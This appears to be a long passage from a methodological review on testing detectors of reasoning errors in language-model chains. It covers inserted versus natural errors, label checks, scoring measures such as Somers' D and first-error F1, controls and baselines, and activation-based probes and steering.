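Labels from a symbolic solver are most certain when a program creates the chain in formal language, as in Chi and Wang's method. They are less certain when a model writes in both ordinary and formal language. For LeanPRM, Claude models wrote mathematical proofs in which each sentence was paired with a line in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. A line can fail because of a technical fault in the Lean code even when the sentence beside it is sound. The errors in these proofs were natural, but inserted errors pose the same labelling problem.

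Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had another model, Claude Opus 5, review a sample of the proofs without seeing the labels. It found no error in 20 of the 47 proofs labeled "incorrect". The researchers then removed the proofs whose first failure seemed to come from the Lean code. They kept the two largest classes of mathematical error, but even there Opus 5 rated 13 of 30 flagged steps as sound. The researchers attribute these disagreements mostly to correct steps whose Lean versions had failed for formal reasons.

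People also find it hard to locate errors. In a pilot study by Yeadon and colleagues, six annotators independently reviewed 18 physics solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 85.9% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43.4% of the time on the exact step. Allowing a difference of one step raised this to 64.3%.

Reviewing is easier when the error was inserted, because reviewers only need to confirm a known edit. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues inserted omissions, contradictions and hallucinations into explanations of moral scenarios. Two annotators checked 120 of the altered explanations and confirmed the intended error in 95.8% of them. They found an additional, unintended error in 3.3%, most often a borderline omission in an explanation where the researchers had inserted a contradiction.

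Knowing what to look for may make an error seem more obvious than it is. The study's 800 participants each saw one chain and did not know whether it contained an error. They reported an error in 69.0% of chains with contradictions, but in only 39.4% of chains with omissions and 15.5% of clean chains. Park and colleagues tried to remove only sentences that mattered to the verdict, but they acknowledge that participants may have thought some of the omitted points were too obvious to mention. In those cases, it is unclear whether the participant missed an error or the label was too strict.

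### Checks by automatic scores

Park and colleagues also used ROSCOE to check their edits. They compared each altered chain with its clean version and measured how far two scores worsened. The results are in Cohen's d, which expresses the average change in standard deviations:

| Inserted error | Missing-Step score | Self-Consistency score |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 2.38 | 0.03 |
| Contradiction | 1.24 | 1.04 |

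Omissions affected the Missing-Step score strongly and left Self-Consistency almost unchanged, as intended. Contradictions affected both scores, but they affected Missing-Step more than Self-Consistency, the score meant to detect them. The researchers explain that negating an important step also changes how the chain lines up with the clean version. This is plausible, but it means a worse Missing-Step score alone can't identify an omission. Nor can it show that a reader needed the missing step, because the score uses the clean chain as its reference and counts any removed content as a loss. The check didn't cover the study's hallucinations, since many of them concerned the image rather than the text.

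A test can become circular if the detector it evaluates was also used to validate it. If a researcher kept only the edits that lowered a ROSCOE score, ROSCOE would do well on the test because the errors it couldn't detect would be gone. Park and colleagues avoided this problem with ROSCOE because they didn't evaluate it as a detector. But they used GPT-5.2 to confirm that each altered chain contained the intended error, and they redid edits that failed. They then tested GPT-5.2 and five other models on the altered chains, so the selection may have favoured GPT-5.2.

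A model's verdict also depends on which errors the prompt mentions. In the same study, a judge found 31% of omissions with a general prompt about factual or logical errors and 79% with a prompt that defined the three types. With either prompt, it flagged 20% of the clean chains, although these had already passed GPT-5.2's screening and human review. With a prompt specifically about missing premises, it found 90% of omissions but flagged half of the clean chains. So if a model has been told what to look for, its confirmation of an error is weak evidence that the error is real.

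Yeadon and colleagues reduced the circularity by not testing GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which had helped to label the errors by debating where they were. However, they accidentally consulted Claude Fable 5 on about three disputed solutions and later tested it. Leaving out its results didn't change their main conclusion.

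## Scoring a detector on inserted errors

Once the labels have passed their checks, the researcher runs the detector on the clean and faulty chains and scores its output. The choice of measure matters because the common ones test different abilities.

### Ranking, verdicts and location

Suppose a detector gives higher scores to chains that look sound, and a researcher tests it on two problems:

| Problem | Clean chain | Faulty chain |
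|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| B | 0.82 | 0.70 |

The easiest measure compares each faulty chain with its own clean version. The clean version scores higher for both A and B, so the detector gets 100%. But outside a test, nobody has a clean version to compare with. Somers' D, the rank correlation introduced earlier, compares every clean chain with every faulty one. Clean chain B scores below faulty chain A, but the detector ranks the other three pairs correctly, so D is (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5.

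Users who want to accept or reject chains also need a threshold. At 0.95, the detector rejects both faulty chains, but it also rejects clean chain B. At 0.75, it accepts both clean chains, but it also accepts faulty chain A. D covers all thresholds, so it doesn't measure how well the detector works at the one its users choose.

Judges that output a verdict don't need a threshold, but sometimes they don't produce one. Taşaltı and colleagues ran each judge three times per solution and compared the approvals with the rejections. A judgment that hit its length limit counted as neither. A solution with one approval, one rejection and one unfinished judgment had no majority, so it didn't count as approved. In a test of error detection, this rule could make a judge look strict when it had only run out of space. To check how much the limit could affect their results, the researchers recalculated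 them with every unfinished judgment counted as an approval.

Locating an error requires a rule for turning step scores into a position. One option is to choose the first step that scores below a threshold. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, instead calculate a probability for each possible position. If c(t) is the probability that step t is correct and the chain has T steps, then

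P(first error at step j) = c(1) · … · c(j − 1) · (1 − c(j))

P(no error) = c(1) · … · c(T)

Suppose a detector gives four steps probabilities of 0.9, 0.55, 0.6 and 0.7 of being correct. A threshold of 0.5 finds no error, because every step is above it. Multiplying the probabilities instead gives a 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.41 chance that the first error is in step 2 and a 0.21 chance that there is no error, so the most likely answer is an error in step 2. Because the two rules can give opposite verdicts on the same scores, a researcher should choose one before the test.

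### First-error F1

The usual measure for locating errors comes from ProcessBench, the collection of natural errors in maths solutions. It combines two accuracies. On faulty chains, the detector must name the exact step where the first error occurs. On clean chains, it must report that there is no error. First-error F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 · A(faulty) · A(clean) / (A(faulty) + A(clean))

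If a detector is right on 90% of clean chains and 60% of faulty ones, its F1, the harmonic mean of the two accuracies, is 2 × 0.9 × 0.6 / 1.5 = 0.72. This is below the ordinary average of 0.75 because the two accuracies differ. A detector that approves every chain has an F1 of 0.

First-error F1 differs from the F1 in PRMBench's score, which combines precision and recall for individual steps. First-error F1 doesn't depend on how many of the test chains are faulty, because each accuracy uses only faulty chains or only correct ones.

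A single F1 can hide where an improvement comes from. Gadetsky and colleagues compared a language-model judge with a PRM that they built from the same model without human labels. Their results on ProcessBench include these two sets of problems:

| Problems | Accuracy on faulty chains | Accuracy on clean chains | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 37% → 44% | 75% → 89% | 0.50 → 0.58 |
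| Omni-MATH (olympiad) | 19% → 34% | 44% → 48% | 0.27 → 0.40 |

On the easier problems, the PRM improved mainly by raising fewer false alarms, while on the harder ones it mainly found more errors. A developer would want to know this, so both accuracies should appear beside the F1.

Gadetsky and colleagues also had PRMs choose the best of eight solutions. Their own PRM reached an average accuracy of 60.1%, while nine PRMs trained with labels scored between 60.0% and 60.8%. They conclude that a PRM can be useful without locating errors perfectly. This is plausible, but all the PRMs scored within 0.8 percentage points of one another, so the test provides little evidence about how much locating errors matters.

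### Thresholds that don't transfer

Golovneva and colleagues looked for a fixed threshold that would work on every dataset. For the combinations of score and error with a high Somers' D, they plotted the middle half of the scores for clean and faulty chains. The two ranges barely overlapped within a dataset, but they did overlap across datasets.

Their example detects repeated steps with Informativeness-Chain, which measures how similar the whole chain is to the whole problem. On EntailmentBank, a threshold of about 0.95 separates clean chains from faulty ones. On EQASC, the same threshold would mark almost every chain as faulty, including the clean ones. EntailmentBank chains copy more than half of their statements from the problem, which probably gives them unusually high scores. The researchers found that other ROSCOE scores and the older text metrics also shift between datasets.

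Calculating D separately for each dataset can't reveal this problem, because a detector could have a D of 1 on both and still reject every clean chain in the second.

One remedy is to set the threshold on clean chains from each new dataset, for example so that the detector rejects 5% of them, and then measure how many errors it catches on other chains. This calibration requires no faulty chains, only chains that someone has already confirmed as sound, though these may be hard to find for a new kind of problem.

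### The share of faulty chains

Most tests contain far more errors than a detector would meet in use. A detector's precision, meaning the share of its alarms that are correct, depends heavily on this proportion. If r is the share of faulty chains it catches, f the share of clean chains it wrongly flags and b the share of chains that are faulty, then

precision = r · b / (r · b + f · (1 − b))

Take a detector that catches 90% of errors and flags 10% of clean chains:

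| Per 1,000 chains | Half are faulty | One in 20 is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty chains flagged | 450 | 45 |
| Clean chains flagged | 50 | 95 |
| Precision | 90% | 32% |

Both columns show the same detector, with D = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, but in the second column about two out of three alarms are false. To reach 90% precision there, the detector could flag at most about 0.5% of clean chains.

PRMBench has the opposite problem. About 97% of its chains contain an error, so a program that flagged every chain would have a precision of about 97%.

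The judge V4-Flash rejected 7% of clean solutions and 82% of those with only a wrong final answer. If one solution in 20 had such an answer and the rest were clean, about 38% of its rejections would be correct. It also rejected 7% of solutions with a wrong number in the middle of the reasoning. Its rejections would therefore give no information about whether a solution contained that error, and its precision would always equal the share of faulty solutions.

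Some researchers report the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision at every threshold. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a study of detectors for false answers to factual questions, uses it because correct and false answers are often unequal in number. Random guessing scores about b, so a result of 0.6 is no better than guessing when 60% of the chains are faulty, but far better when 5% are. Results from tests with different proportions of faulty chains are therefore not comparable.

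### Reporting the best score

ROSCOE and ReCEval each contain several scores, so the researchers had to choose which results to report. For each error, Prasad and colleagues reported the highest correlation among a method's variants. In their main comparison, Golovneva and colleagues reported the highest correlation across both the error rules within each dataset and the scores in each ROSCOE group.

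Taking a maximum inflates a result even if no variant is better than the others. Suppose three variants all have a true D of 0.40, and a researcher measures them on two small sets of chains:

| Variant | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| B | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| C | 0.37 | 0.41 |

The best result on the first set is variant B's 0.52, which is 0.12 too high because B was lucky on that set. A researcher who uses the first set to choose B and the second set to measure its result would report 0.39 instead. This estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, because the second set played no part in the choice.

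The inflation grows with the number of variants and shrinks with the number of chains. ROSCOE has 11 scores that don't need a correct chain for comparison. The best of 11 independent, useless scores would still have an average D of about 0.18 on 50 clean and 50 faulty chains. ROSCOE's scores overlap, so the inflation would be smaller, and it can't explain results above 0.9.

A more serious problem is that nobody knows in advance which error a chain contains. ReCEval's best results for hallucinations and negation come from different scores, so a user who can't switch scores for each error won't get the published results. ROSCOE's maximum over rules reflects only the easiest error in each dataset.

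Golovneva and colleagues also omitted correlations that weren't statistically significant before taking the maximum. This removes some noise, but a significant correlation can still be too small to be useful. On ProofWriter, one of the older metrics passed the significance test with a D of 0.011. Even if none of the 11 scores could detect errors from any of the eight rules on EntailmentBank, about four of the 88 correlations would still pass at the usual 5% level.

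The researcher should make every choice about the detector, including the threshold and the sign of the score, on data separate from the test data. All versions of a problem should be in the same split. Otherwise, a detector could be chosen on a clean chain and tested on the same chain with an error inserted.

### More errors or more editing?

Golovneva and colleagues inserted one, two or three errors per chain using randomly chosen rules, and expected detection to improve as errors accumulated. ROSCOE's alignment and similarity scores were more consistent than the older metrics. The older metrics did worse on MATH, where the number of errors had little effect on them or on ROSCOE's grammar and predictability scores. The researchers suggest that language models have trouble detecting edits such as a replaced operation.

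If a detector's score changes with the number of inserted errors, it may be measuring how bad the reasoning is or only how much the text was edited, since three errors change more of the text than one. Adding one, two or three harmless edits to the clean chains would help to separate these explanations.

### Harmless edits as a control

A harmless edit changes the text without breaking the reasoning. It should resemble the inserted error in size and place. In the Moon chain, an error might change "so the Moon orbits Earth" to "so the Moon does not orbit Earth". A matching harmless edit could change it to "so the Moon travels around Earth". Another could swap the two given facts, since neither depends on the other.

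Suppose a detector's average score is 0.90 for clean chains, 0.65 after harmless edits and 0.60 after errors. Errors lower the score by 0.30, but harmless edits lower it by 0.25, so comparing faulty chains only with clean ones could overstate the detector's ability to find errors. The researcher should therefore calculate Somers' D between the faulty chains and the harmlessly edited ones, as well as between the faulty and clean chains.

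Besides the harmless edits described earlier, Shihab and colleagues added neutral filler to chains as a control. The filler lowered the correlation between Math-Shepherd's scores and correctness by 0.012, less than a tenth of the drop after restatements or reordering, so extra text alone explains little of those larger drops. Adding confident phrases had about as much effect as adding filler, so their wording probably had no additional effect on this detector. The researchers call the filler's small effect statistically insignificant, although the range they give for it, 0.007 to 0.017, excludes zero.

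Their results also show why a change in the average score isn't enough to judge a control. Restatements lowered Math-Shepherd's average by only 0.027 but substantially weakened its ability to separate correct chains from faulty ones. An edit can raise some scores and lower others while barely changing the average. Conversely, an edit that shifted every score by the same amount would leave D unchanged but could push many chains across a threshold.

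Other tests of harmless edits give mixed results. In *Reward Under Attack* (2026), rephrasing barely changed the scores of two PRMs, but many chains with hallucinated reasoning also kept high scores. A detector can thus be insensitive to wording and still miss errors. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes reWordBench, a set of 28 edits that preserve meaning, including paraphrases. These edits greatly reduced the accuracy of reward models that score whole responses rather than steps.

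Control edits also need to be checked for damage to the reasoning. Reordering was the riskiest of those Shihab and colleagues used, but annotators found that 3.6% of the restatements and 1.1% of the confident phrases had damaged the reasoning too.

The harmless-edit control matters most when a detector appears to succeed. Taşaltı and colleagues deleted the last quarter of each solution's reasoning and put the final answer back, which left a visible gap. Their judges accepted these solutions almost as often as the unedited ones. Interpreting that result doesn't require the control, because the judges barely reacted to the edit.

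### Trivial baselines

A trivial baseline is a program that can't check reasoning, such as one that counts words. If it detects inserted errors well, the test contains a shortcut.

Prasad and colleagues included ROUGE-2, which counts the pairs of neighbouring words that the chain shares with the problem. On EB-challenge, its D was −0.01 for hallucinations and −0.02 for negation, consistent with the low ROUGE-1 results, so shared word pairs can't explain ReCEval's high scores on these errors. For repeated steps, however, ROUGE-2 reached 0.43, compared with 0.66 for ReCEval. A detector may therefore be able to achieve much of ReCEval's performance on repetition without understanding the chain.

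Length is an even simpler baseline. *The Illusion of Progress* found that the mean and spread of answer lengths matched or outperformed more complex detectors, including semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings vary. The errors occurred naturally in answers to factual questions, so the result may not carry over to inserted errors in reasoning chains. But length is easy to check, and many of the model-written errors described earlier changed the number of steps.

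*The Illusion of Progress* also shows how labels can favour a detector that relies on a shortcut. On one set of questions, a detector based on how predictable the text was had an AUC of 0.852 with labels from a word-overlap score, but 0.584 with labels from a language model. This is a drop of about 31%. The paper reports it as 45.9% because it divides the difference by the lower AUC instead of the original one.

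Useful baselines for inserted errors would include word overlap, the number of words and steps, and a classifier that sees the chain without the problem. For first-error detection, a program that always guesses the most common position would also help. A strongly negative D is as much a warning as a strongly positive one, as with the missing steps in EQASC.

### Results for each error type

An average detection rate over error types depends on how many of each type the researcher inserted. V4-Flash, the judge, detected 82% of wrong final answers and 7% of wrong numbers in the middle of the reasoning. Its overall rate would be 74.5% if nine in ten inserted errors were wrong final answers and the rest were wrong numbers in the middle, and 14.5% if those proportions were reversed. Neither average describes the judge better than the two separate rates.

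Separate results need enough chains for each type. A test with 1,000 faulty chains but only 20 omissions can say little about omissions.

### Confidence intervals over pairs

Clean and faulty versions of the same chain are not independent, since they share a problem and most of their text, and often receive the same verdict from the detector. An analysis that groups the versions of each chain can detect smaller differences than one that treats them as independent.

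Taşaltı and colleagues did this with 720 solutions, 72 from each combination of two models and five sets of problems. For a single acceptance rate, they used Wilson intervals, which remain reliable near 0% and 100%. A rate of 93% has a 95% interval of about 91% to 95%. To compare two versions, they used McNemar's test, which counts only the solutions whose verdict changed. Suppose ten verdicts change, eight from accept to reject and two from reject to accept. If the edit had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about 11% of the time, and one at least as uneven as nine to one about 2% of the time.

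The test found no evidence that wrong numbers in the middle of the reasoning changed the acceptance rate of any of the three judges. A test with too few solutions could also miss a large effect, so the researchers bootstrapped an interval for the paired difference by repeatedly drawing solutions at random, with replacement, and recalculating the difference. For V4-Flash and Qwen3.6, the interval stayed within 1.5 percentage points of zero. If the same acceptance rates had come from two unrelated groups of 720 solutions, V4-Flash's interval would have extended to about 2.6 points.

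The bootstrap also works for Somers' D. Each draw should take a clean chain together with all its altered versions. If a test has several chains per problem, as Shihab and colleagues' does, drawing whole problems is safer.

Intervals for step labels need the same care. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), a checker wrongly marked one early statement as false, and this led it to flag 18 consecutive steps. Counting those as 18 separate mistakes would exaggerate the amount of evidence. If each chain has m steps and verdicts within a chain have an average correlation of ρ, then n step verdicts are worth roughly

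n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

independent ones. With ten steps per chain and a correlation of 0.3, 1,000 verdicts carry about as much information as 270 independent ones. Drawing whole chains in the bootstrap accounts for this without an estimate of ρ.

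## Detectors that read a model's internal activations

Most of the detectors so far judge the text of a chain, so their output doesn't depend on who wrote an error. For a detector that reads activations, an inserted error may be a poor substitute for a natural one. A natural error comes from a computation that went wrong inside the model. When a researcher inserts an error, the model reads a mistake it did not make, and its internal states may reflect only that the sentence is unexpected.

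### Reading an error and making one

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. The model uses the last layer's activations to calculate a probability for every possible next token. When it writes, it picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

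In the pencil problem, step 2 should be 72 − 8 = 64. After "72 − 8 =", a model that subtracts correctly might give "64" a probability of 0.97 and "60" a probability of 0.001. If a researcher inserts "60" anyway, the model reads a number that conflicts with its own calculation. A weaker model that gets the subtraction wrong might give "60" a probability of 0.6, so the error is not unexpected when the model writes it. Surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability, measures how unexpected each "60" is. It is −ln 0.001 = 6.9 for the inserted error and −ln 0.6 = 0.5 for the natural one.

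A model's activations at any point depend only on the text up to that point, so the same text produces the same activations whoever wrote it. Activations on inserted and natural errors therefore differ only because the text differs. Natural errors are mostly ones to which the model assigned a fairly high probability, while inserted errors can include many that it would almost never write. Models usually choose tokens with some randomness, though, so they occasionally make unlikely errors too.

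If a detector responds to surprise, an unlikely but correct sentence should set it off too. The pencil problem gives four cases:

| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | "72 − 8 = 64" | "72 − 8 = 60", from a model that subtracted wrongly |
| Unlikely | "72 − 8 = 8 × 8" | "72 − 8 = 60", inserted where the model expected 64 |

An error detector should flag the right-hand column, while a surprise detector would flag the bottom row. A test that compares clean chains with inserted errors uses only the top-left and bottom-right cells, where both detectors give the same result. Adding "72 − 8 = 8 × 8" distinguishes them, because only the surprise detector would flag it. This is a harmless edit like those in the previous section, but the researcher chooses it for its low probability.

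Surprise can still be useful. If a model predicts 64 because it has done the subtraction, its surprise at someone else's 60 is well founded. But surprise won't help detect the model's own mistake if it predicted 60 all along.

### Errors at the start of a model's thinking

*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* used GPT-5 to write the opening of a reasoning chain for each problem. Each opening read like someone thinking aloud and ended right after a wrong calculation. The researchers placed this text at the start of a model's thinking and let the model continue. They tested Qwen3-4B and three R1 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

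In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The inserted reasoning contains the error 3 + 4 = 6. R1-32B continued from this error to get 10 eggs and $20, but in its final answer it wrote 3 + 4 = 7 and gave the correct $18.

The researchers averaged each model's activations over all the tokens of the final answer. They then trained a linear probe, a classifier based on a weighted sum of activations, to distinguish two kinds of run that ended in the correct answer: those with correct reasoning and those with an inserted error that the model never corrected in its thinking. At each model's best layer, the probe's AUC was at least 0.998 on grade-school problems from GSM8K and at least 0.996 on harder problems from MATH500.

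The probe uses activations from after the thinking has ended. Its almost perfect result therefore shows that it can detect when an answer follows faulty reasoning, but not that it can detect the faulty calculation when it occurs.

The probe might also have learned to recognise corrupted reasoning in general. To check this, the researchers applied it to runs in which the model did not recover from the inserted error. The probe classed 64% to 68% of these as recoveries, compared with at least 98.6% of the real recoveries. The researchers consider the lower figures close to the 50% expected from guessing. Clean runs are a better comparison, and the probe presumably almost never classes those as recoveries, given its near-perfect results. By that standard, corrupted reasoning without a recovery is enough to make the probe report one about two-thirds of the time.

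A second probe, trained only on runs with an inserted error, learned to separate recovered runs from unrecovered ones. Its AUC was between 0.89 and 0.99 on GSM8K, so the activations contain information about recovery. But the final answer disagrees with the preceding reasoning in recovered runs and usually agrees with it in unrecovered ones, so the probe could be detecting this disagreement. Neither comparison includes an unlikely but correct calculation.

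### Steering with the critique vector

The researchers also tested whether changing the activations changes the model's behaviour. They calculated the average difference between the two kinds of run,

v = average of (activations with inserted error − activations with clean reasoning)

and added a multiple of v to the activations at one layer while the model worked. They call v the critique vector. The tokens it favours most include "Wait" and "however" in R1-32B and "wrongly" and "Nope" in Qwen3-4B. On GSM8K problems with inserted errors, adding v raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just above 50%.

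The vector also affected how well the models found natural errors. The table gives their first-error F1 on ProcessBench, in percent:

| Model | v subtracted | No change | v added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 75.4 | 80.3 | 82.6 |
| R1-8B | 39.2 | 41.2 | 43.2 |
| R1-14B | 71.3 | 73.1 | 75.2 |
| R1-32B | 74.0 | 77.3 | 79.6 |

The gains are small but consistent, whereas adding the model's vector for the word "wrong" had no consistent effect. A direction derived from inserted errors is therefore also relevant to natural errors. However, the solutions in ProcessBench came from other models, so this experiment, too, tests how models read errors rather than how they make them.

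Results on ordinary problem-solving are less clear. The paper reports that adding v consistently raises scores on four unaltered benchmarks, but several scores in its table stay the same or fall slightly. The GSM8K results are also hard to interpret because the paper gives Qwen3-4B's accuracy on the unaltered benchmark as 57.7% in this comparison and about 96% in another.

The same paper contains some of the best evidence that models treat the two kinds of error differently. From its GSM8K results, one can calculate how often a model gave the right answer after wrong reasoning:

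| Model | After natural errors | After inserted errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 5% | at least 20% |
| R1-8B | 11% | at least 55% |
| R1-14B | 7% | at least 77% |
| R1-32B | 9% | at least 74% |

The figures for inserted errors are minimums because they count every chain as wrong, even those where the model openly corrected the error. Some of the figures for natural errors are based on only a few recoveries.

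The researchers conclude that models hardly use their ability to critique unless someone inserts an error. A simpler explanation is that natural errors occur on problems the model finds hard, while the researchers also inserted errors into easy ones. R1-32B can easily add 3 and 4, for example. When the researchers ended its thinking immediately after the inserted error, it still gave the right answer 80% of the time. The training examples for a probe trained on such recoveries mostly show a capable model overriding a mistake it would probably not have made itself.

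### How much likelihood explains

*Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) compares an activation-based detector directly with likelihood. The model reads a multiple-choice question followed by each possible answer in turn. The detector scores the activations from each reading and selects the answer with the highest score. The errors in these tests are therefore wrong answers supplied to the model, although the title suggests errors the model made.

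The detector combines three kinds of information: how the activations change from one layer to the next, which of 128 learned reference points is closest to them, and the direction in which they point at six layers. The researchers trained it on one benchmark at a time and tested it on others. The table gives its average accuracy, in percent, on reasoning benchmarks that it had not trained on, using Llama-3.1-8B:

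| Trained on | Linear probe | Changes between layers only | Full detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 64.1 | 63.2 | 75.2 |
| ARC-Easy (science) | 64.0 | 67.0 | 73.9 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 56.0 | 60.8 | 70.4 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 58.1 | 65.7 | 72.7 |
| Social IQa (social situations) | 55.3 | 62.6 | 72.0 |
| HellaSwag (likely continuations) | 45.6 | 58.2 | 66.7 |

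The full detector transferred better whichever benchmark it was trained on, though not to every target benchmark. After training on HellaSwag, it reached only 38.1% on MMLU, a broad exam with four options per question.

The researchers also had the model choose answers using only the average log-probability of each answer's tokens. They compared this method with the detector on the reasoning benchmarks and on two kinds of factual test. In FACTOR, each wrong option changes one fact in an otherwise correct text. In VitaminC, the model checks a claim against a passage.

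| Test | Likelihood alone | Detector |
|---|---|---|
| Eight reasoning benchmarks | 55.1 | 73.1 |
| FACTOR, encyclopedia text | 57.9 | 51.9 |
| FACTOR, news | 72.3 | 58.2 |
| FACTOR, expert text | 74.6 | 69.5 |
| VitaminC | 65.1 | 67.1 |

FACTOR's wrong options closely resemble inserted errors, and on all three FACTOR sets likelihood alone beat the detector. An activation-based detector that measured only how improbable the text was under the model could therefore do well on a test with small inserted edits. Training a detector on the FACTOR texts did not always help. A linear classifier trained on them scored 52.6% on the encyclopedia text and 61.5% on the news, both below the scores for likelihood.

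On at least 73.1 − 55.1 = 18% of the questions in the reasoning benchmarks, the detector must have chosen a correct answer over a wrong one that the model found more likely. This is close to the test with "72 − 8 = 8 × 8", and it means that the detector can't be measuring this form of likelihood alone. But the result applies only to choosing between complete answers. The researchers did not test whether the detector can judge a single answer, and the setup doesn't require it to find a wrong step.

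### Errors the model made itself

*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* describes a detector trained on the model's own errors. The researchers could not use existing datasets such as PRM800K, which contain text and labels but not the internal computation that produced each step. Instead, they had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct write new reasoning chains for three tasks, which were evaluating Boolean expressions, evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving GSM8K word problems. A program labelled the steps for the first two tasks. A larger Llama model labelled the GSM8K steps, and the researchers reviewed a substantial share of those labels by hand.

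The method, circuit-based reasoning verification (CRV), has four stages:

1. The researchers replace part of each layer with a transcoder, a component trained to give nearly the same output while using only a few active features at a time. Some features have a recognisable meaning, such as multiplication.
2. For each step of the chain, a program traces which features influenced the output and through which connections. The result is a graph of the computation.
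3. The program summarises the graph with statistics such as the number of active features, their strength and the density of the connections.
4. A classifier learns to predict from these statistics whether the step is wrong.

The table gives the AUC for CRV with different training data and for two baselines that use only the model's output. The baselines are the probability of the chosen tokens and an energy score calculated from the raw outputs before the model converts them to probabilities.

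| Detector | Boolean | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Energy score | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| CRV trained on Boolean | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| CRV trained on arithmetic | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| CRV trained on GSM8K | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| CRV trained on all three | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.71 |

Token probability was a weak predictor of these natural errors, which is expected if the model assigns fairly high probability to its own mistakes. FACTOR uses different tasks and a different measure, so its results aren't directly comparable with these, but the contrast fits the argument about surprise.

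CRV's statistics include the probability of the output, so likelihood could still have contributed. Removing the group of statistics that contains this probability lowered the AUC on arithmetic from 0.92 to 0.90, so most of CRV's success there must come from other information.

Errors in arithmetic expressions and errors in word problems are both natural, yet a detector trained on one performed close to chance on the other. If natural errors in different tasks have such different internal patterns, a detector trained on inserted errors may not recognise natural ones, even if both kinds involve a wrong sum.

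CRV is also far from practical use. To catch 95% of the errors, it would have to flag 37% of the correct steps in arithmetic and 80% in GSM8K. The researchers present it as a scientific instrument because it requires a lot of computation.

They also used it to repair two errors. In one, the model was given 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), calculated 5 + 9 = 14 and then wrote 7 × 14 = 98, multiplying too early. CRV flagged the step, and the graph contained an unusually active feature associated with multiplication. When the researchers set this feature to zero and let the model repeat the step, it wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the correct answer, 147. They corrected the other error by strengthening a feature that was not active enough. These repairs suggest that the features were involved in causing the errors, but two cases are too few to establish how often such repairs work.

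### Where the inserted text appears

An error can appear in the model's own output or in a message from the user. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, compared these two placements with the same question and the same error. In the first, the model continued its own faulty reply. In the second, it wrote a new reply to a user whose message contained the error. Tsui defines the blind spot as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after error in own output) / (accuracy after error in user's message)

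If a model reaches the right answer in 80% of cases when the error is in the user's message but in 20% when it is in the model's own reply, the blind spot is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 75%.

The tests covered trivial questions, GSM8K solutions to which GPT-4.1 had added errors, and flawed model solutions from PRM800K. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without special training in long reasoning, but it was small or negative in reasoning models. Most of the failures don't seem to come from a lack of knowledge, since adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average.

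Tsui also compared the activations at the last token of the error when it was in a user's message and when it was in the model's own output. The average difference had a similar direction across the three sets of problems. Shifting the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B along this direction, towards the user-message state, generally made the models correct more errors in their own output. Random shifts of the same size mostly had little effect.

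Placement therefore changes the activations even when the wording stays the same. A detector trained on errors in user messages may work differently on a model's own output. If clean chains appear in the model's output and faulty ones in user messages, a detector could separate them by placement alone. To test monitoring of a model's own reasoning, both versions should appear where that reasoning normally appears, as in the experiment with Janet's eggs. The chain can go in a user message when the aim is to test how a model judges someone else's work.

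Tsui's comparison has two limitations for this purpose. First, moving the error to a user message changes more than its apparent author. The model also begins a new reply, in which it could solve the problem again without noticing the error. Second, the accuracy figures measure whether the model corrects itself, and a detector might find signs of an error that the model leaves uncorrected. The effect of "Wait" suggests that the model often has the information it needs to correct the error.

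An inserted error differs from a natural one even when it is placed in the model's output. When Tsui showed models their own uncorrected errors in a user message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may have lacked the knowledge to recognize the rest.

### Designs that narrow the gap

One way to avoid the problem is to let the model write until it makes an error by itself. If it goes wrong at a step with probability p, this takes 1/p attempts on average. Only 0.2% of the Boolean steps in CRV's data were wrong, which would mean about 500 attempts per error. Sampling more randomly would produce errors faster, but more of them would be unlikely tokens, which brings back the problem of surprise.

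Resampling a single step many times would also produce correct and wrong continuations of the same chain, with the same problem, style and position. Their activations are identical up to the first token that differs, so a detector can only distinguish them from that token onwards. To study the state that leads to an error, a researcher has to compare different chains. CRV did this with the model's own errors, comparing correct and wrong steps across many problems.

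A second design matches the likelihood of inserted and clean steps. The researcher writes several correct and several wrong versions of a step, calculates each version's average log-probability per token, and keeps pairs with nearly equal averages. The probabilities must come from the model whose activations the detector uses, since another model may assign different ones. Two steps can have the same average even if one contains a very unlikely token, such as the "60" in "72 − 8 = 60", so the probabilities of their least likely tokens should match too.

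Two studies, *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* and *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory*, test whether a detector outperforms a likelihood baseline. This is a weaker safeguard than matching, because a detector can beat the baseline and still rely partly on low likelihood. In the experiment with Janet's eggs, GPT-5 was told to make the reasoning plausible, but that doesn't ensure that the tested models assigned the wrong number a high probability. Matching discards the errors that are least likely under a model, so its results apply mainly to errors that are plausible under that model.

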